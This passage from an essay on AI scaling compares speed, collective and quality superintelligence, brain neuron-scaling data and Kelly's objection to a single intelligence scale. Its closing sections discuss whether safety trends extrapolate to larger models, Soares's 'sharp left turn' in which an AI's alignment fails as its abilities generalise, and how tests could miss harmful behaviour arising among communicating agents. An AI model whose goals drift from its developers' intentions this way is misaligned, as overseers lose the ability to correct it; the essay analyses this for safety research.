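Speed does have natural units, which may be why it features in the most dramatic predictions. Chalmers imagines a series of machines, each of which needs two years of its own time to build a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. The first step takes two calendar years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and so on. After ten generations and just under four calendar years, the latest machine is 1,024 times as fast as the original but only 2.6 times as intelligent.

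Hutter argues that extra speed is not the same as extra intelligence. If someone sped up a simulated world and all its inhabitants equally, the inhabitants would notice nothing. If only one inhabitant became faster, that inhabitant could think longer about each observation but would receive less new information per hour of thought. Adding inhabitants would leave each as limited as before, although a larger society might invent more each year. According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), the AI researcher Toby Walsh similarly argues that a dog will never beat a decent human at chess, however fast it thinks.

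Chalmers replies that enough speed can be hard to tell from intelligence. He imagines a being that could do in one second what hundreds of brilliant scientists did in five years on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. It would work about 160 million times as fast as the whole project, and he considers it many levels beyond us even if its methods were no cleverer than ours. Speed helps only with problems that a mind could eventually solve anyway, and the dog and the scientists differ in which problems those are.

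*Superintelligence 5*, a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, describes the three kinds of superintelligence he distinguishes. A speed superintelligence does what a human can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence combines many smaller minds and is especially good at tasks that they can divide among themselves. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans can't do in practice, much as humans can do things that other animals can't.

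According to the same summary, Bostrom holds that these systems have different "direct reach", because each is best at different tasks, but the same "indirect reach", because each could eventually create the others. If their direct reach differs, equally large improvements of different kinds produce different abilities, which contradicts path independence. But the shared indirect reach implies a version of path independence in which every route leads to the same abilities given enough time.

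That version is of limited use to a forecaster because it gives no estimate of how long the conversion would take. A fast mind that had to wait for experiments might take a long time to build a better one. The argument also applies only to systems already beyond some threshold. A dog, however fast it thinks, doesn't have the same indirect reach as a human.

### What an enlarged brain would be

Comparisons between animals are often the main evidence that larger minds are better. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues made such comparisons more precise by dissolving brains into a uniform liquid and counting the cell nuclei in samples of it. They found that brain mass increases faster with the number of neurons in rodents than in primates. Across rodent species, mass grows roughly as N^1.55, where N is the number of neurons, because the neurons also get larger on average.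 Across primates, mass grows roughly in proportion to N. Doubling the number of neurons therefore nearly triples a rodent brain's mass but only doubles a primate brain's.

| Brain | Mass | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Capybara (a rodent) | 76 g | 1.6 billion |
| Rhesus macaque (a primate) | 87 g | 6.4 billion |
| Human | 1.5 kg | 86 billion |
| Rodent brain with the human number of neurons | about 37 kg | 86 billion |
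| Rodent brain with the human mass | 1.5 kg | about 11 billion |

The last two rows extrapolate from the capybara's figures using the exponent 1.55. For example, the human number of neurons is about 54 times the capybara's, so the mass is multiplied by 54^1.55, or about 480. Herculano-Houzel's own estimate of this mass is 35 kg.

"A rodent brain scaled up to human size" could therefore mean one with as many neurons as a human brain or one with the same mass, and the first would have almost eight times as many neurons as the second. The small network with two infinitely wide versions had a similar ambiguity, because its behaviour at one width didn't determine how to widen it. Both brain rules describe differences between evolved species, and they don't predict what would happen if someone enlarged a particular animal's brain.

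The primate rule supports one popular claim about scale, that the human brain is a larger version of other primates' brains. Its mass is about what the rule predicts for its number of neurons, and Herculano-Houzel calls it a linearly scaled-up primate brain. Chimpanzees have roughly a third as many neurons, but this doesn't show that tripling the number would give a chimpanzee human abilities. Humans also differ from chimpanzees in language, in the length of childhood and in how much each generation learns from earlier ones, and a chimpanzee with three times as many neurons would still grow up among chimpanzees.

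Total neuron counts are also a weak guide to ability. An African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a human, but about 98% of them are in the cerebellum, which is heavily involved in coordinating movement. The elephant's cerebral cortex has only about 5.6 billion, against 16 billion in the human cortex. Even counting only cortical neurons doesn't put humans ahead of every animal, since one study estimated that long-finned pilot whales have about 37 billion.

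McDaniel (2005), cited in the forum thread *Draft of Muehlhauser and Salamon Intelligence Explosion*, reports a correlation of about 0.35 between brain size and IQ in humans. Brain size would account for only about 12% of the variation in IQ. But human brains differ in size far less than the brains of different species do, so this doesn't show that a much larger brain would bring little benefit.

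Building a human brain with ten times as many neurons would involve further design choices. By the primate rule, it would weigh about 15 kg and be a little over twice as long in each direction, so signals at the same speed would take about twice as long to cross it. If each neuron kept the same number of connections, the share of other neurons it connects to directly would be a tenth of what it is now. Keeping that share the same would require 100 times as many connections in total. Wolfram's suggestion that a bigger brain could hold more in mind may be right for only some of these designs.

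### One larger brain or many ordinary ones

The same tenfold increase in computation could instead run one ordinary brain ten times as fast, or ten ordinary brains at normal speed. Cotra's forecast from the human brain used only the number of operations, so it doesn't distinguish between these cases.

*Superintelligence 5* compares a person running at ten times normal speed with ten people working in parallel, on the task of quickly finding a fact online. The fast person would find it in a tenth of the time, while the ten people would be only a little quicker than one. The fast person speeds up every step of a job, whereas Amdahl's law limits what ten people gain if some steps have to be done in sequence. No comparable calculation exists for a brain with ten times as many neurons, because nobody knows how such a brain would approach the job.

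The post concludes that a fast mind can do almost anything at least as well as a comparable group can. One possible exception is a group whose members bring different knowledge and approaches, though a fast mind could also try different approaches one after another.

Commenters on the post disagreed about how much extra minds contribute. One calculated that important advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, about as much as the number of scientists rose, and blamed poor organisation, because scientists can't keep up with most of what others discover. Another, who had worked on graphene, replied that scientists do the easy experiments first. The early Nobel-winning work required a sheet of graphene and a few wires, while later papers needed several materials stacked in precise positions without damage.

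The explanations fit the same facts, as a third commenter pointed out, but they have very different implications for scaling. If organisation is the problem, better communication between minds could greatly increase the value of adding more of them. If the easy discoveries have run out, even well-organised groups will face diminishing returns. Park and colleagues' experiments with communicating agents support the first explanation for some games, but each game is new to the agents, so the results provide little evidence about a field where the easy discoveries have already been made.

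### Kelly's objection

The writer Kevin Kelly thinks such comparisons rest on a mistake about intelligence. In *The AI Cargo Cult*, Kelly (2017) complains that people picture intelligence as a single line from a small animal to a genius, as if it were the volume of a sound in decibels. On his website, The Technium, he concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. Writing about machines that think differently from us in *Call Them Artificial Aliens*, Kelly (2015) had earlier described human intelligence as a "society of intelligences" that occupies a small corner of the possible kinds.

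Hutter's preferred measure puts every system on a single line by giving it a number between 0 and 1. The number is the system's expected performance averaged over all possible environments, with simpler environments counting for more. This lets Hutter ask precise questions about the most intelligent possible system. But, as with Wei's weighted sum of accuracies, two systems can have the same average and be good at entirely different things.

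Kelly's premise that intelligence has many dimensions is stronger than his conclusion. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply from CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre, finds his arguments unconvincing. One way to answer him is to accept the premise and compare systems on each dimension. A system that is at least as good as humans on every dimension and better on some is smarter in a meaningful sense, and this comparison doesn't require weighing musical ability against algebra.

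A series of models can achieve this kind of improvement even when no single step does. Suppose a system has 20 independent abilities, and each generation improves each ability by half a unit on average, with a standard deviation of one unit. The next generation has about a 0.06% chance of being better at all 20, but after 25 generations, the newest system has about an 88% chance of beating the original at all 20. Kelly could therefore be right not to call any model simply smarter than its immediate predecessor, and a long enough series of models could still surpass humans at everything.

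The calculation assumes that every ability improves on average, which may not be true of a given scaling path. Chen and colleagues' looped model, for example, kept up with a larger one in reasoning but not in factual knowledge. A developer could scale up in a way that leaves some abilities unchanged indefinitely. The common factor in benchmark scores doesn't rule this out, because it describes only the models developers have chosen to build.

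An AI could also be dangerous or transform the economy without surpassing humans at everything. One that is far better than any human at persuasion or breaking into computers could be dangerous even if it had no musical ability. When the philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that our own point of view will distort any measure of intelligence we devise, Chalmers replied that such a measure would at least capture something we care about. Kelly's objection does not refute claims about a specific ability, though claims about intelligence in general need more defence.

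### Predicting how scaled-up models will behave

In debates about AI risk, people often treat present models as small versions of the systems they worry about. Suppose a company finds that each larger model in a series follows safety instructions more reliably than the last. Someone who expects this trend to continue will say that a scaled-up version should be safer still. In the notation of the first section, the company has measured one property of f(x(s)) along its own path, and this person has extended the curve.

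That inference holds only if the curve doesn't bend and either later models stay on the path or safety depends on a summary number that also covers the new path. Earlier experiments give reasons to doubt that safety depends on such a number. Models with equal pre-training loss responded differently to fine-tuning, so they could also respond differently to safety training. Agents that shared notes solved games they had almost never solved alone. Testing a single agent would have missed that ability, and could also miss harmful behaviour that depends on communication.

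In *A Central AI Alignment Problem* (2022), Nate Soares of MIRI predicts a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly begin to work in many new domains while the methods that kept it aligned with human intentions stop working. He compares this to human evolution. Natural selection shaped our ancestors to leave descendants, and their general abilities later took people to the Moon. But the aim of leaving as many descendants as possible did not carry over in the same way, since people also invented contraception.

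Soares expects many routes to lead to the same broad ability to solve problems, which resembles path independence, but he doesn't expect them to lead to the same goals. If models converge on similar representations of the world, as Huh's team proposes, that would make his expectation about abilities more plausible without making the models' goals any more alike.

Evolution may be a poor model of the path that AI developers are following. It produced general intelligence in one lineage, with no means of inspecting organisms or correcting their goals directly. Developers can test a model between stages of training, and since 2024 they have added abilities partly through reinforcement learning on particular kinds of task. If models keep gaining abilities piecemeal, there may be no single point at which everything changes.

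Defenders of Soares's argument can answer that intermediate tests don't rule out a threshold further on. The thresholds that Du and colleagues saw on hard tests are evidence that an ability can appear with little warning, but not that many abilities cross their thresholds together or that alignment fails when they do.

In *The Alignment Problem in Different Capability Regimes* (2021), AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris helps clarify such disagreements by observing that researchers often have systems of very different capability in mind when they discuss alignment. People need not worry that a vastly superhuman system will misunderstand what they want through incompetence, but they may be unable to understand its plans. Incompetence is a real concern with a system at about human level, but people have a better chance of checking its work. A safety method that works well for one kind of system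 may therefore be useless for the other.

His distinction is useful, but a single level of capability is too coarse if abilities don't rise together. A model might be far better than people at finding flaws in software and worse than people at judging what its users would want. Such a model would be in different regimes for different tasks, and it could be more dangerous than one at human level in both. A researcher would need to know how capable it is at each kind of task, not just its overall score, to decide which safety results apply to it.

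The lack of a canonical path affects claims of danger and claims of safety differently. To show that a dangerous system is possible, someone needs to identify only one path to it, just as Chalmers needs only one type of system to argue for an intelligence explosion. To show that developers will build such a system, they also need a reason to think developers will take that path. To assure the public that future models will be safe, they have to account for every path developers are likely to take, including combinations of inputs nobody has tried yet.

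Developers could narrow down those possibilities by varying inputs separately instead of increasing them together, as Kricheli's team did when measuring loss. They could take one model, change the amount of reinforcement learning, the reasoning time, the harness or the number of agents, and repeat the same safety tests after each change. If the results stayed the same after every change, developers would have good reason to expect them to hold for models scaled up in any of those ways. If, say, only the number of agents made a difference, developers would know to repeat the tests before deploying a larger group.
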